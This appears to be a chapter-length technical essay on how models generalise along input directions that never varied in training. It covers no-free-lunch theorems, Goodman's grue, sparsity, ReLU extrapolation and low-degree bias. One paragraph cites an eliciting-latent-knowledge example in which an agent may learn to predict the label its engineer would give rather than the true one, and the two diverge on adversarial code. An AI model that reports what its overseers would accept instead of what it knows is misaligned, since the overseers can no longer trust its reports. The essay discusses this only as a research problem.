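A good description of the inputs can still solve the problem. Chen and colleagues use the target $4x_1 + 3x_2$, where each input is 1 or −1 and $x_2$ is always 1 in training. Suppose an engineer gives a linear model only the combination $z = 0.8x_1 + 0.6x_2$. Training contains $z = 1.4$ with the label 7 and $z = -0.2$ with the label −1. The line through these points is $y = 5z$, which equals the target everywhere, including where $x_2 = -1$. If the engineer instead chooses $z = 0.6x_1 - 0.8x_2$, a line still fits both training points, but at $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = -1$ it predicts about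 17.7, when the true value is 1.

For language models, the right description is much less clear. The forum post *broadening the training set for alignment* discusses widening training along abstract dimensions such as ethics or instruction-following. When asked how to characterise those dimensions, the author replies that they don't know and don't think anyone else does. Until someone can characterise them, nobody can check whether a training set covers them.

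### Whether several rules really fit

How many rules fit the data depends on which rules the learner considers. Suppose it considers only linear rules with a constant term,

$$y = a + bx_1 + cx_2$$

Noise-free labels at the points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) give $a$, $a+b$ and $a+c$, which determine the rule on the whole plane, including at distant points such as (1000, −50). If the target is linear, these three examples are enough for any environment in which the two inputs take new values, however far those values are from the training points.

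Now let the learner also use the product of the inputs:

$$y = a + bx_1 + cx_2 + dx_1x_2$$

The product is zero at all three training points, so the training data do not constrain $d$. If the three labels are zero, the rules $y = 0$ and $y = x_1x_2$ both fit, but at (1, 1) they give 0 and 1. The answer there is open even though each input varied in training and the training points span the plane. This is because, if the product is treated as a third input, the training points become (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the third coordinate is always 0, like the reading from the dead blue sensor. Whether training data determine a rule depends on the span of all the features the rule might use, and there can be far more of these than raw inputs.

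The training points also do not always need to span the input space. If the learner knows that both inputs have the same effect on $y$, so that $y = a + b(x_1 + x_2)$, the outputs at (0, 0) and (1, 0) determine $a$ and $b$, even though $x_2$ never varied.

The third premise is thus false if the class of rules is narrow enough. But someone has to choose the class, and a linear learner would fit the three labels of zero just as well if the true rule were $x_1x_2$. Neural networks can represent a very wide range of rules, so the premise is usually true for them.

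Better labels don't remove the ambiguity either. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), a paper on getting AI systems to report what they know, gives an example in which every training label is correct. The human engineer is also right throughout training, so the agent could learn to predict either the correct label or the label the engineer would give. Both policies are optimal in training, but they behave differently on adversarial code, where the two labels differ.

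### The no-free-lunch theorem for added dimensions

That leaves the premise that nothing besides the data picks out the right rule. Chen and colleagues prove what follows if one takes it literally and gives every rule that fits the data equal standing. They study training on a low-dimensional subspace and testing in a higher-dimensional space. Let $X_0$ be the inputs that can occur in training and $X$ the larger set that can occur at test, both finite. Let $c_1$ and $c_2$ be two rules that agree on $X_0$, and let $F$ contain every function on $X$ that agrees with them there. $F$ is then the set of all possible truths that are consistent with training. For any distribution that can produce every input in $X$, the theorem is

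$$\sum_{f \in F} \mathbb{E}_x[\ell(c_1(x), f(x))] = \sum_{f \in F} \mathbb{E}_x[\ell(c_2(x), f(x))]$$

Summed over all the possible truths, the two rules have the same expected loss.

The proof treats familiar and new inputs separately. On the familiar inputs $X_0$, both rules agree with every function in $F$, so their losses are equal. $F$ contains a function for every combination of labels on the new inputs, so at each new input, each label is correct for the same number of functions. With two labels, any prediction at a new input is wrong for exactly half the functions in $F$.

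In a small version of the camera, red, green and blue are each on or off, and blue is always off in training. There are four training inputs and four new ones, and 16 ways to label the new ones. Whatever rule the learner picks, it gets all four right in one of the 16 cases, three in four cases, two in six, one in four and none in one. The average is two out of four, whether the rule ignores blue, flips its answer when blue is on or came from tossing coins. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) explains the general idea by pairing each labelling on which a classifier does well with its inverse, on which it does badly.

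Chen and colleagues state their theorem for any loss function, which is too broad. The proof requires every prediction to have the same total loss over the possible labels. Counting errors has this property, but Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, note that such theorems can fail for other losses. For example, if the possible labels are 0, 1 and 2 and the loss is squared error, predicting 1 gives a total loss of $1 + 0 + 1 = 2$, while predicting 0 gives $0 + 1 + 4 = 5$. Predicting a middle value therefore does better on average, which is also why zero was a sensible blue weight when 3 and −3 were equally likely.

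### What the average over all functions leaves out

The more serious limitation is that the sum runs over every function in $F$, so a truth that ignores blue gets the same weight as each of the other 15. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that a uniform distribution over all possible truths amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, because the labels a learner has seen then carry no information about the ones it hasn't.

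The proof also doesn't use dimension. It needs only some new inputs, which could be new pictures of red cups from the same broken camera. By this average, a classifier should do no better than chance on those pictures either, yet classifiers do far better. So the theorem cannot explain why a missing direction is worse than an ordinary unseen picture. The difference must come from the assumptions that learners use. One is that similar pictures have similar labels, which is a much better guide to another red cup than to what happens when a whole channel switches on.

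A related theorem for optimisation, where an algorithm searches for the best value of a function, has a similar limit. Igel and Toussaint explain in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that when all functions in a set are equally likely, all algorithms perform equally on average only if the set is closed under permutation, meaning that shuffling any function's values among its inputs gives another function in the set. They add that the problem classes people care about in practice are unlikely to have this property. Arithmetic lacks it, since shuffling the answers to all possible sums gives something that is no longer addition.

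David Wolpert, who published the first no-free-lunch theorems, treats the uniform average over problems as a mathematical tool, not a description of the world. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), he says that an algorithm's performance depends on how well it is aligned with the problems it meets. The fact that real problems are not uniformly distributed doesn't show that a particular algorithm suits them. One of Wolpert's examples is anti-cross-validation, which chooses the candidate that does worst on held-out data. Without some assumption about the problems, there is no reason to prefer ordinary cross-validation to it.

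Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that most standard methods take a class of rules as an input alongside the data, and provably do well relative to that class. This seems right, and it shows that the fourth premise is about the choice of class. If the engineer gives the learner only rules that ignore blue, ordinary training is a good way to find the best of them. The engineer has to find out some other way whether that rule works on blue cups, because that depends on the class.

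### Adding a fourth digit

The right assumption is easy to state in the addition example of Chen and colleagues. Each sum can be written as a series of columns, starting with the units. For 345 + 212 the columns are (5, 2), (4, 1) and (3, 2), and any further column is (0, 0). The fourth column is always (0, 0) in three-digit sums, so a learner trained only on them may ignore that column and give 557 for 1345 + 2212 instead of 3557.

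A learner that assumes every column works the same way has much less to learn. The routine for one column takes two digits and a carry of 0 or 1, so there are only $10 \times 10 \times 2 = 200$ cases. Three-digit sums contain all of them, because a carry can enter the second and third columns. The fourth column therefore adds no new cases, even though its position is new.

In a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, the designer can build in part of this assumption through the position embedding, which represents where each symbol stands. Chen and colleagues analyse a simplified model with a weight for each pair of positions. If each pair has its own weight, training on short inputs does not set the weights for later positions. If all pairs at the same distance share a weight, training on inputs of length three sets the weights for distances 0, 1 and 2, and the model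 reuses them at later positions. The model is then correct on longer inputs if and only if the true rule gives no weight to distances above 2.

Sharing weights by distance fails when the symbols to be combined are not always the same distance apart. For example, if a string lists the digits of each number in reverse, without padding, 123 + 45 becomes "321+54=" and the two units digits are four symbols apart. In 12 + 45, which becomes "21+54=", they are three apart, so no single distance picks out the digits to add. Chen and colleagues therefore designed an embedding called RPE-Square, which compares how far each digit is from a marker such as the plus sign or the start of the string. They trained transformers on four-digit additions in this format and tested them on five-digit ones. The network failed with ordinary relative positions but reached nearly perfect accuracy with RPE-Square after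 200,000 training steps. This test added only one digit, but in a copying task, training on lengths of 1 to 5 also generalised to lengths of 6 to 10 with RPE-Square and not with the ordinary embedding.

### Emeralds and the preference for simple rules

A preference for simple rules can determine which rule is chosen when the data alone do not. Goodman's "grue" puzzle is the classic reason to doubt that the chosen rule will be the right one.

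In Goodman's own version, no emerald has to change colour. An object is grue if someone examines it before a certain time $t$ and it is green, or if nobody examines it before $t$ and it is blue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" still have the same supporting cases, but they imply different colours for emeralds first examined after $t$.

The constant factor here is the date. Every emerald in the evidence was examined before $t$, and gathering more emeralds before $t$ cannot change that. All training data have this problem, because they all come from before the model's use. If a model could succeed only when every factor had varied in training, no model could succeed, since no dataset contains examples from the future. The strong form of the coverage claim must therefore be false.

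Goodman (1983) argues in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* that appealing to the regularity of nature doesn't help defend the green rule unless we can tell which regularities to expect to continue: "Regularities are where you find them, and you can find them anywhere." He reminds his lecture audience that every word they have heard so far came before the final sentence of the lecture. This regularity has had no exceptions, but nobody expects it to continue to the end.

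Goodman's solution is that valid predictions follow the regularities that people have habitually described in their language and used to make predictions. People have long used "green" this way, but not "grue". This plausibly explains which predictions people accept, but it doesn't guarantee that the next emerald will be green. Goodman thinks it is a mistake to demand such a guarantee.

Aaronson and colleagues offer a more mathematical answer. If the features are the date and the type of stone, the green rule uses only the type, while the grue rule uses both, so a learner limited to one-feature rules cannot choose the grue rule. More generally, they consider rules that use at most $k$ of $n$ features. With enough training examples, every such rule that fits the data will very probably have low error in a new environment, provided that the features used by the learned rule or the true rule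 have the same joint distribution as in training. All other features may change arbitrarily. The number of examples needed grows only with $k \log n$ as features are added.

The learned rule has to be part of that condition, because the rule that swaps cats and dogs when a pixel turns yellow needs only two features, the animal and the pixel. To exclude it, the learner has to prefer rules that use one feature to rules that use two. That preference leads to the wrong rule if the correct label does depend on both.

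Sparsity also depends on the choice of coordinates, because a rule that uses one coordinate may use several after a rotation. Aaronson and colleagues give a second version of their theorem for rules that depend on a few directions in the input space, whether or not those directions line up with the axes. This version handles rotations but not the change from red, green and blue to hue, which is nonlinear.

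There is some evidence that a preference for few features helps in practice. Aaronson and colleagues trained a model on Californian census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, and tested it on Texans. They varied a penalty that controls how many of the 711 input columns the model uses. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on high and low earners.

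| Columns used (average) | Held-out Californians | Texans |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

The model with 702 columns did slightly better than the one with 102 on the Californian data, but almost ten points worse in Texas. Using very few columns also hurt performance. The experiment didn't isolate a factor that was constant in California, so it supports sparsity as a general practice more than as a solution to the dead sensor.

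### Limiting how much features can change

Another way to replace the fourth premise is to assume that features which were stable in training will remain fairly stable later. Ye, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, turn this into a definition of when a problem is learnable. They start with the variation of a feature $\phi$ across a set of environments $E$:

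$$V(\phi, E) = \max_y \sup_{e, e' \in E} \rho\big(P(\phi^e \mid y),\, P(\phi^{e'} \mid y)\big)$$

Here $\phi^e$ is the feature's value in environment $e$, and $\rho$ is a distance between distributions. If $\rho$ is total variation distance, it is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. For each label, the formula finds the two environments in which the feature's distribution differs most.

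They also measure a feature's informativeness. For each pair of labels, they find the environment in which the feature separates the two labels least, and average this separation over all pairs.

An expansion function $s$ limits how much the variation can grow. It must be increasing, with $s(x) \geq x$ and $s(0) = 0$, and it must approach zero as $x$ does. A problem is learnable if there is some expansion function $s$ and some threshold $\delta$ such that

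$$V(\phi, E_{all}) \leq s\big(V(\phi, E_{avail})\big)$$

for every feature whose informativeness in the available training environments $E_{avail}$ is at least $\delta$. If $s(x) = 3x$, for example, an informative feature with a variation of 0.1 in training can have a variation of at most 0.3 over all environments.

Ye and colleagues illustrate an unlearnable problem with images of the digits 0 and 1. In every training environment, 0s have a red background and 1s have a blue background. In every other environment, the colours are swapped. Background colour is highly informative in training, and its variation is 0 across the training environments but 1 across all environments. An expansion function would therefore need $s(0) \geq 1$, but $s(0)$ has to be 0, so no such function exists.

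In the subtler case of the dead sensor, the blue value is always zero for both cups and bowls, so it is uninformative and any informativeness threshold above zero excludes it. But features can also combine shape and blue. For example, a feature could indicate a cup by its shape but flip when blue is above zero. This feature is informative and perfectly stable in training, but it reverses in an environment where everything is blue. The problem is unlearnable if the learner's features include it, though this obstacle disappears if no feature can use blue. Someone must therefore still decide which features the definition allows.

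When a problem is learnable, Ye and colleagues can bound the gap between the worst risk over all environments and the worst risk in training. If the model's last step is linear, the gap is at most a constant times $s(\epsilon)$, where $s$ is the expansion function and $\epsilon$ is the largest variation of any normalised combination of the model's features in training. They construct problems in which even the best classifier with that much variation has a gap of at least another constant times $s(\epsilon)$. The expansion function is therefore a good measure of the difficulty, but nobody can calculate it from the training environments alone, because it depends on the unseen environments.

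Ye and colleagues estimated the expansion function for Office-Home, a standard collection of images in several styles, using about two million features from thousands of trained networks. With no threshold for informativeness, some features were almost constant across the available styles but varied a lot across all styles, so no expansion function could bound the variation. With a threshold of 0.15 or more, one could. This result is encouraging, but they needed images from the unseen style to obtain it.

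They also tried choosing between trained models by validation accuracy minus a penalty for variation. This raised average accuracy in unseen environments by 0.6 to 1.7 percentage points on three image benchmarks, compared with choosing by validation accuracy alone. This method wouldn't help with the dead sensor, for the same reason that held-out pictures from the broken camera don't.

### The versions of the claim that survive

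Without any assumption about the rule, a guarantee requires training to contain every input that can occur later, and each input must keep the same label. Training inputs that only span the input space are not enough, as the product $x_1x_2$ shows. An image with only 1,000 black-or-white pixels has $2^{1000}$ possible values, so no realistic training set comes close to containing them all. This applies even to ordinary test pictures from the same camera, so every useful learner already relies on assumptions.

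If we make assumptions, training has to cover only what they don't determine. The table lists what training must cover in several of this section's cases, provided the assumption is true and the labels contain no noise.

| What the learner assumes | What training must contain |
|---|---|
| The same input always has the same label | Every input that can occur later |
| The rule is linear in two inputs, with a constant term | Three points that are not on one line |
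| The rule may also use the product of the inputs | A suitable fourth point, such as (1, 1) in addition to (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) |
| Every column of a sum follows the same routine | All 200 column cases, in any position |
| Blue is irrelevant | No variation in blue |

Causal assumptions can reduce the requirement in a similar way. *Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2026) proves that two additional environments can be enough for a model to generalise to interventions on a causal system, provided that every source of noise in the system shifts between environments. The training data therefore need not include every environment that the interventions could produce. The paper also shows that one can detect from the data when some sources have not shifted.

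Zhao's general requirement is similar. Training and use must share something, such as a mechanism or a representation, the training environments must vary enough to expose unstable cues, and the learner must rely on the stable structure rather than shortcuts. An engineer can check some of this in the data. But someone who leaves out blue as irrelevant needs evidence from outside the broken camera's pictures, such as knowledge of how cups and bowls differ or a few pictures from a working camera.

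## What neural networks do along a direction that training never varied

A trained network will still output something for a blue cup if nobody supplies the missing knowledge about blue. In a linear model, that output depends on the initial blue weight. A neural network can represent far more rules. Training doesn't pick at random among those that fit the data, even though they rank equally under the no-free-lunch theorem. Since 2020, researchers have worked out which rule training tends to pick, mostly for small or idealised networks.

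### Weights that keep their initial values

A simple network has one layer of hidden units, or neurons. Each neuron multiplies the inputs by its own weights, adds up the results and outputs the sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. This function, $\max(0, z)$, is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. The network's output is a weighted sum over its $m$ neurons:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} u_i \max(0,\, w_i \cdot x)$$

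As in the linear model, gradient descent only adds multiples of training inputs to $w_i$, so if the blue sensor is dead during training, every neuron's blue weight keeps its initial value. Adding layers on top doesn't change this, because they affect only the size of the multiples.

However, a leftover weight has a less predictable effect here than in a linear model. Suppose the labels follow $y = 2r$ and a one-neuron network learns to output $2\max(0,\, r - 0.5b)$, where −0.5 is the initial blue weight. At $r = 1$, the output is correctly 2 when $b = 0$, but it falls to 1 at $b = 1$ and to 0 at $b = 2$, where the neuron switches off. Further increases in blue have no effect. At $r = 5$, the neuron stays on until $b = 10$, so the effect of blue depends on red. Training also set the output weight to 2, which doubles the effect of blue.

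Melamed and colleagues calculate how sensitive such a network is to changes outside the span of its training data. Their network has $d$ inputs with standard random initial weights, the data lack $\ell$ dimensions, and $k$ of the $m$ neurons are on for a given training input. Only the first layer is trained. With probability at least $1 - e^{-\ell/16}$, the gradient of the output in the missing directions has a length of at least

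$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{2\,m\,d}}$$

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers, of which 1,024 are blue. If the blue sensor is dead and half the neurons are on, the bound is $\sqrt{1/12}$, or about 0.29. At that rate, a carefully chosen change of about 0.11 in each blue value, some up and some down, would shift the output by about 1. Ordinary changes have much less effect because the leftover weights are random. For example, raising every blue value from 0 to 1 would typically shift the output by only about 0.3.

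Melamed and colleagues prove separately that a small change can reverse the network's answer, since a large gradient doesn't guarantee this. The same direction works for many inputs, because moving along it increases the output of neurons that count against the current answer without increasing the output of those that support it. But the proof requires $\ell \geq 32(m-1)\log(m^2 d)$, which for the dead blue sensor allows at most three neurons. It therefore shows that the problem can occur, but provides little evidence about networks of realistic size. Smaller initial weights or a strong enough weight penalty make the network less sensitive.

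Training leaves more unchanged than the parameters tied to exactly constant inputs. In *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian*, Belrose and Scherlis (2024) trained a network with 64 hidden neurons and 4,810 parameters on small images of handwritten digits. They calculated how a small change to the initial parameters would alter the final ones. Training magnified the change along about 500 directions in parameter space and shrank it along about 750. It left the change almost unaltered along about 3,000 directions.

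Moving the trained network's parameters along one of these 3,000 directions had virtually no effect on its predictions for new digits from the same dataset. On images of random noise, it had about as much effect as moving them along any other direction, and it also had a clear effect on digits with inverted colours. The untouched directions were similar across random starting points and even with shuffled labels, but they almost disappeared when noise replaced the training images. The inputs therefore mainly determine which directions training leaves untouched. The network was tiny, although part of the experiment was repeated on one more than ten times larger.

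### Straight lines beyond the data

Leftover weights explain why the output can change in a missing direction. The shape of that change depends on the type of neuron. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved that ReLU networks become linear along every ray that leaves the origin. If $v$ is a direction and $t$ is the distance already travelled, then for any further step $h > 0$

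$$f((t+h)v) - f(tv) \to \beta_v h \quad \text{as } t \to \infty$$

The slope $\beta_v$ can differ from one direction to another. Getting within $\epsilon$ of it requires a distance of order $1/\epsilon$. The network becomes linear along the ray because each neuron eventually stays either on or off, and a sum of neurons that no longer switch is linear.

The proof covers two-layer networks in the neural tangent kernel regime, where the network is infinitely wide, its random initial weights have a particular scale, and gradient descent on the squared error takes infinitesimally small steps. Under these conditions, training gives the minimum-norm solution of a linear model with infinitely many features. Each feature is active in one half of the input space and zero in the other.

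Xu and colleagues also tested ordinary networks with two or four layers. For each of more than 2,000 combinations of dataset and training settings, they followed 5,000 random directions outwards from the edge of the training data and fitted a straight line to the network's outputs along each. Over 96% of the fits had an $R^2$ above 0.99, where 1 means perfectly straight. The networks therefore failed to continue quadratic, cosine and square-root functions beyond the training data. With suitable settings, they could continue the sum of the inputs' absolute values, which is linear along every ray.

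A ReLU network's output also becomes linear along any other straight line, because the network has finitely many linear pieces. If someone keeps raising the blue value of a picture while keeping red and green fixed, the output eventually changes at a constant rate. The broken camera's pictures do not determine that rate.

### Why full rank is not enough

Even though a linear target also continues in a straight line, a ReLU network needs more than full-rank training inputs, meaning inputs that span the input space, to recover it. Full rank is enough for a linear model without a constant term when the data are noise-free.

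Take a single input with training values 1, 2 and 3 and labels 2, 4 and 6. The linear model finds a slope of 2 and predicts −2 at $x = -1$. A ReLU network can fit the same data with

$$f(x) = 2\max(0, x) + c\max(0, -x)$$

for any $c$, and its output at $x = -1$ is $c$. The neurons behind the second term are off for every training input, so gradient descent never changes them. The input varied in training, but the feature $\max(0, -x)$ was always zero. It is a missing direction in the same way as the product $x_1x_2$ was for the three points in the previous section.

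Xu and colleagues prove that the idealised network learns a linear target exactly if the training set contains $d$ mutually perpendicular inputs and their $d$ opposites. When inputs are sampled at random, the network converges to the target as the number of examples grows, provided the support includes a connected set that every ray from the origin meets. A cube around the origin satisfies this condition, but a cube in which every coordinate is positive misses most directions, even though its points span the input space.

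The experiments testing this used linear targets of 1, 2 or 32 inputs and 10,000 training examples. The baseline training data covered all directions. In the "fix1" version, the first input was 0.1 in every training example while the others varied. Other versions kept some or all of the inputs positive, or kept them negative. The test data covered all directions over a wider range than the training data. Networks trained on all directions had small percentage errors, while those trained on restricted data had much larger errors and often failed to continue the linear rule.

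The fix1 data illustrate the difference between the two conditions. With two or more inputs, they have full rank because the first input is fixed at 0.1 rather than zero, so a linear model without a constant would recover every weight. But they contain no examples in which the first input is zero or negative, which leaves out about half of all directions. Xu and colleagues suggest that spurious correlations can cause a similar problem by leaving some combinations of features out of the training data.

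The variation a network needs in training depends on its architecture. Xu and colleagues trained graph neural networks, which process sets of nodes joined by links, to find the largest number of links at any node. They built a maximum operation into the network and proved that it learns the task if four quantities vary enough between training graphs: the largest and smallest numbers of links, and each of these multiplied by how many nodes have it. Consistent with the theorem, errors on larger graphs were higher after training on rings, where every node has two links, than after training on varied graphs. But networks trained on complete graphs, where every node links to every other, also did well. Complete graphs fail the condition, as rings do, because their largest and smallest numbers of links are equal. The condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary.

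### Rules a network can represent but cannot observe

In *Exactness at Inference* (September 2026), Rocha, Dutra and colleagues separate two requirements that the experiments above combine. A target is representable if some setting of the network's weights computes it exactly. It is observable if the training data determine which representable rule is correct. For example, a ReLU network can represent a sawtooth line with fifty teeth, but after training on three of them it will not produce the other forty-seven.

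The dead sensor creates a problem of observability. A ReLU network can easily represent $2r - g + 3b$, so a larger network would not help. By contrast, no ReLU network can represent a parabola exactly over an unlimited range, however widely the training data are spread.

Rocha and colleagues' condition for observability in piecewise-linear networks is that every corner of the target lies inside the training region. This is sufficient for one input but not for several. A linear target has no corners, so the fix1 data satisfy the condition, but Xu and colleagues' networks still went wrong. With several inputs, the data must also determine the target's slope in every direction.

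*Exactness at Inference* mainly claims that a model generalises outside its training distribution only if it computes something structurally equivalent to the process that generated the data. This is plausible for exact answers at any distance from the training data, but too strict as a test of usefulness. The census model scored 86.8% on Texans, though it surely doesn't reproduce the process that determines incomes.

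The 2020 theorem of Xu and colleagues is about ReLU networks, but many current language models use smoother functions such as GELU. In the same work, Rocha and colleagues trained 15 GELU networks on $y = x^2$ between −3 and 3. Of these, 14 grew without limit on both sides, even though a single GELU neuron flattens out on one side. At $x = 200$, one of them gave about 1,100, while the true value is 40,000. Networks with sigmoid neurons, whose outputs are bounded, levelled off.

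The outputs of many image networks don't keep growing in a straight line either. On eight datasets with distribution shifts, Kang and colleagues found that as inputs became more unusual, the networks' outputs tended towards a constant, the single prediction that would have given the lowest average loss in training. A classifier trained on 60% cups and 40% bowls would then give about 60% confidence to "cup" for any sufficiently strange picture. Rocha and colleagues discuss this finding and attribute the difference to layers that keep internal activity within limits and to outputs that have to be probabilities. They therefore restrict the claim of unlimited growth to networks that predict an unbounded number and have no such layers.

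Another of their experiments suggests that agreement between networks trained from different random weights is only weak evidence that they are right about an unfamiliar input. The target was $1/r^2$, where $r$ is the distance from the origin. At distances outside the training range, ordinary ReLU networks had an error of 2.42, but their disagreement was only 9% of that. They were all wrong in the same direction because they continued the curve as a straight line. Networks given only $r$ remained accurate at angles absent from training, with an error of 0.046, but had an error of 4.88 at new distances.

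### A frozen bit

When each input has only two possible values, we can list every rule that fits the training data and see which one the network learns. *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies Boolean functions, whose inputs are each −1 or 1. In its simplest case, one input is always 1 during training and −1 afterwards.

Every such function can be written in exactly one way as a weighted sum of products of different inputs. Its degree is the number of inputs in the longest product with a nonzero weight. For example, the majority vote of three inputs is $\frac{1}{2}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - x_1x_2x_3)$, which has degree 3.

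Abbe and colleagues compare rules more finely by adding up the squared weights at each degree. The minimum-degree interpolator is the rule that fits all the training data with the smallest total at the highest degree. Ties go to the rule with the smallest total at the next degree down, and so on. There is always exactly one such rule.

Suppose the target is $x_1x_2 + x_1x_3x_4$ and $x_1$ is always 1 in training. The table compares three of the rules that fit.

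| Rule | Total at degree 3 | Total at degree 2 | Total at degree 1 | Mean squared error when $x_1 = -1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1x_2 + x_1x_3x_4$ (the target) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1x_2 + x_3x_4$ | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| $x_2 + x_3x_4$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 8 |

The minimum-degree interpolator is $x_2 + x_3x_4$, which ignores $x_1$. When $x_1 = -1$, the target becomes $-(x_2 + x_3x_4)$, so the learned rule gives the negative of the right answer. On half of these inputs, $x_2$ and $x_3x_4$ cancel, and the target and the learned rule are both zero. On the other half, one is 2 and the other is −2, for a squared error of 16, so the average squared error is 8. A model that always answered zero when $x_1 = -1$ would have an average squared error of only 2.

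A preference for low degree would of course give the right answer if the target were $x_2 + x_3x_4$.

Abbe and colleagues prove that this preference exists in random features models, which are two-layer networks whose first layer keeps its random weights while training sets only the output weights. The share of the random features made up of products of $k$ inputs shrinks roughly as $1/d^k$, where $d$ is the total number of inputs. Longer products therefore require larger output weights, and gradient descent from zero finds the smallest weights that fit. With 100 inputs, each extra factor in a product raises the necessary squared weight about a hundredfold. The proof assumes that the target depends on a small, fixed number of inputs while the number of neurons and then the total number of inputs grow without limit. It also excludes some types of neuron. The preference is weaker with ReLU,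 and neurons that square their input produce no preference for degree 1 over degree 2.

Proofs also exist for linear networks, which have several layers but no ReLU and so can represent only linear rules. For a linear target, the lower-degree alternative to a frozen input is a constant, and depth can shift the fit towards that constant. When the blue sensor was stuck at 1 and every label was 3, gradient descent gave the blue weight and the intercept 1.5 each. Suppose the blue weight is instead a product of two factors that both start at 0.01, and the intercept starts at zero. The gradient for each factor is proportional to the other factor, so the product hardly moves at first, and the intercept fits most of the label before the product can grow. With very small steps, the intercept ends at about 2.96 and the blue weight at about 0.04. If the two factors start at 0.1, the results are about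 2.19 and 0.81.

Abbe and colleagues prove that the frozen input's weight goes to zero as the initial weights shrink. Their proof covers networks with this product structure and ordinary two-layer linear networks whose second-layer weights start large enough. They conjecture the same result for deeper linear networks, and their experiments support it.

The evidence for transformers is experimental. Abbe and colleagues trained small encoder-only transformers, in which every position can use information from every other, on three functions with 15 inputs. Averaged over ten runs, the learned functions were close to the minimum-degree interpolators. One target was the product $x_0x_1$. Both inputs varied in the training data, but they were never both −1. The minimum-degree interpolator is $x_0 + x_1 - 1$, which matches the product on the other three combinations but gives −3 instead of 1 on the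 missing one.

### Where the preference for low degree weakens

In the same tests, an ordinary network with four hidden layers learned a mixture of the target and the low-degree rule, and so did a two-layer network scaled to let its features change more during training. Higher learning rates could increase the target's share. When the target was the product of four inputs, one of them frozen, and there were no other inputs, a transformer almost recovered the true product. With a few irrelevant inputs added, it learned the low-degree rule instead.

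The most erratic results came from transformers with causal attention, where each position can use only itself and earlier positions, as in most language models. Abbe and colleagues removed the position embeddings and trained these networks on the product of two inputs out of 16, with one of the two frozen at 1. They call the target's share of the learned rule the leakage. When the frozen input changes to −1, a network with leakage $\alpha$ outputs $1 - 2\alpha$ times the other input. The correct output is −1 times that input. The last two columns below are calculated from the average leakage over ten runs.

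| Target | Frozen input | Leakage | Output after the change | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_0x_1$ | $x_0$ | 0.55 | $-0.10\,x_1$ | 0.81 |
| $x_{14}x_{15}$ | $x_{15}$ | 0.47 | $0.06\,x_{14}$ | 1.12 |
| $x_2x_8$ | $x_2$ | 0.15 | $0.70\,x_8$ | 2.89 |
| $x_2x_8$ | $x_8$ | 0.00 | $1.00\,x_2$ | 4.00 |

A network that always output zero would have an error of 1. The networks in the top two rows came close to that, while the frozen input had no effect on the output of the network in the last row. The last two rows differ only in which of the two inputs was frozen. With position embeddings, the highest leakage in any of the eight arrangements tested was 0.17. So even for a task this simple, an architectural detail that seems unrelated to the frozen input can affect what the network does when that input changes.

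### Features that vary only in easy examples

Training can also leave a weight uncorrected even when the data vary along its direction. In *Classification with Large-Step Gradient Descent* (November 2026), Tarmoun, MacDonald and colleagues show this for logistic regression, a linear classifier whose loss falls towards zero as its correct answers become more confident. They call the data non-spanning when the support vectors, the examples closest to the boundary between the classes, do not cover all the directions in which the dataset varies.

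One of their experiments uses examples with three inputs. Each example is multiplied by its label, so a positive score is always correct. The hard examples are then $(1, 1, 0)$ and $(1, -1, 0)$, and the easy ones are $(4, 0, 2)$ and $(4, 0, -2)$. The third input helps as often as it hurts, so its weight should be zero. The weight starts at 0.15, and only the easy examples can correct it, because the third input is zero in the hard ones.

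As the weight on the first input grows, the classifier becomes confident about the easy examples much sooner than about the hard ones. The force pulling the second weight to zero falls roughly as $1/t$, where $t$ is the number of training steps, while the force on the third falls roughly as $1/t^4$. The second weight eventually reaches zero because the sum of $1/t$ over all steps grows without bound, but the third levels off before reaching zero because the sum of $1/t^4$ is finite.

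Tarmoun and colleagues trained this classifier for 20,000 steps at ten learning rates from 0.01 to 10. They also trained a second classifier with additional hard examples, $(1, 0, 0.8)$ and $(1, 0, -0.8)$, in which the third input varies. The original classifier kept a larger third weight than the second, and the gap widened at high learning rates, where early steps overshoot zero and can make the weight grow. They then tested both classifiers on examples near $(1, 0, 2)$ and $(1, 0, -2)$, a simple model of a background feature whose relation to the label reverses. The third weight left after training lowers the score on one of these groups by twice its size.

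This leftover weight cannot be detected from the training loss. No learning rate is safe in general, because larger steps reduced the leftover weight in some other versions of the experiment and reduced it only up to a point in others. These results are all for linear classifiers with three inputs, and Tarmoun and colleagues leave deeper networks to future work.

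## How many training environments it takes to expose a misleading feature

Most of the training sets discussed so far came from a single environment. Data from several environments contain evidence about which features are unreliable, as with the cows on grass. Researchers have calculated how many environments a learner needs before this evidence rules out every misleading feature. Their answers range from two environments to more than twice as many environments as misleading features, depending on how they assume the environments differ.

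### Colored MNIST

The usual test case is Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues made from the MNIST handwritten digits. The task is to tell low digits (0 to 4) from high ones (5 to 9). They flipped a random 25% of the labels, so a classifier that uses only the digit's shape is right at most 75% of the time. They then coloured each digit red or green according to its label, but swapped the colour in 10% of the images in one training environment, 20% in the other and 90% in the test environment.

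| Rule | Accuracy at 10% disagreement | At 20% | At 90% (test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape only | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Colour only | 90% | 80% | 10% |

On the pooled training data, colour is right 85% of the time and shape 75%, so ERM has every reason to use colour.

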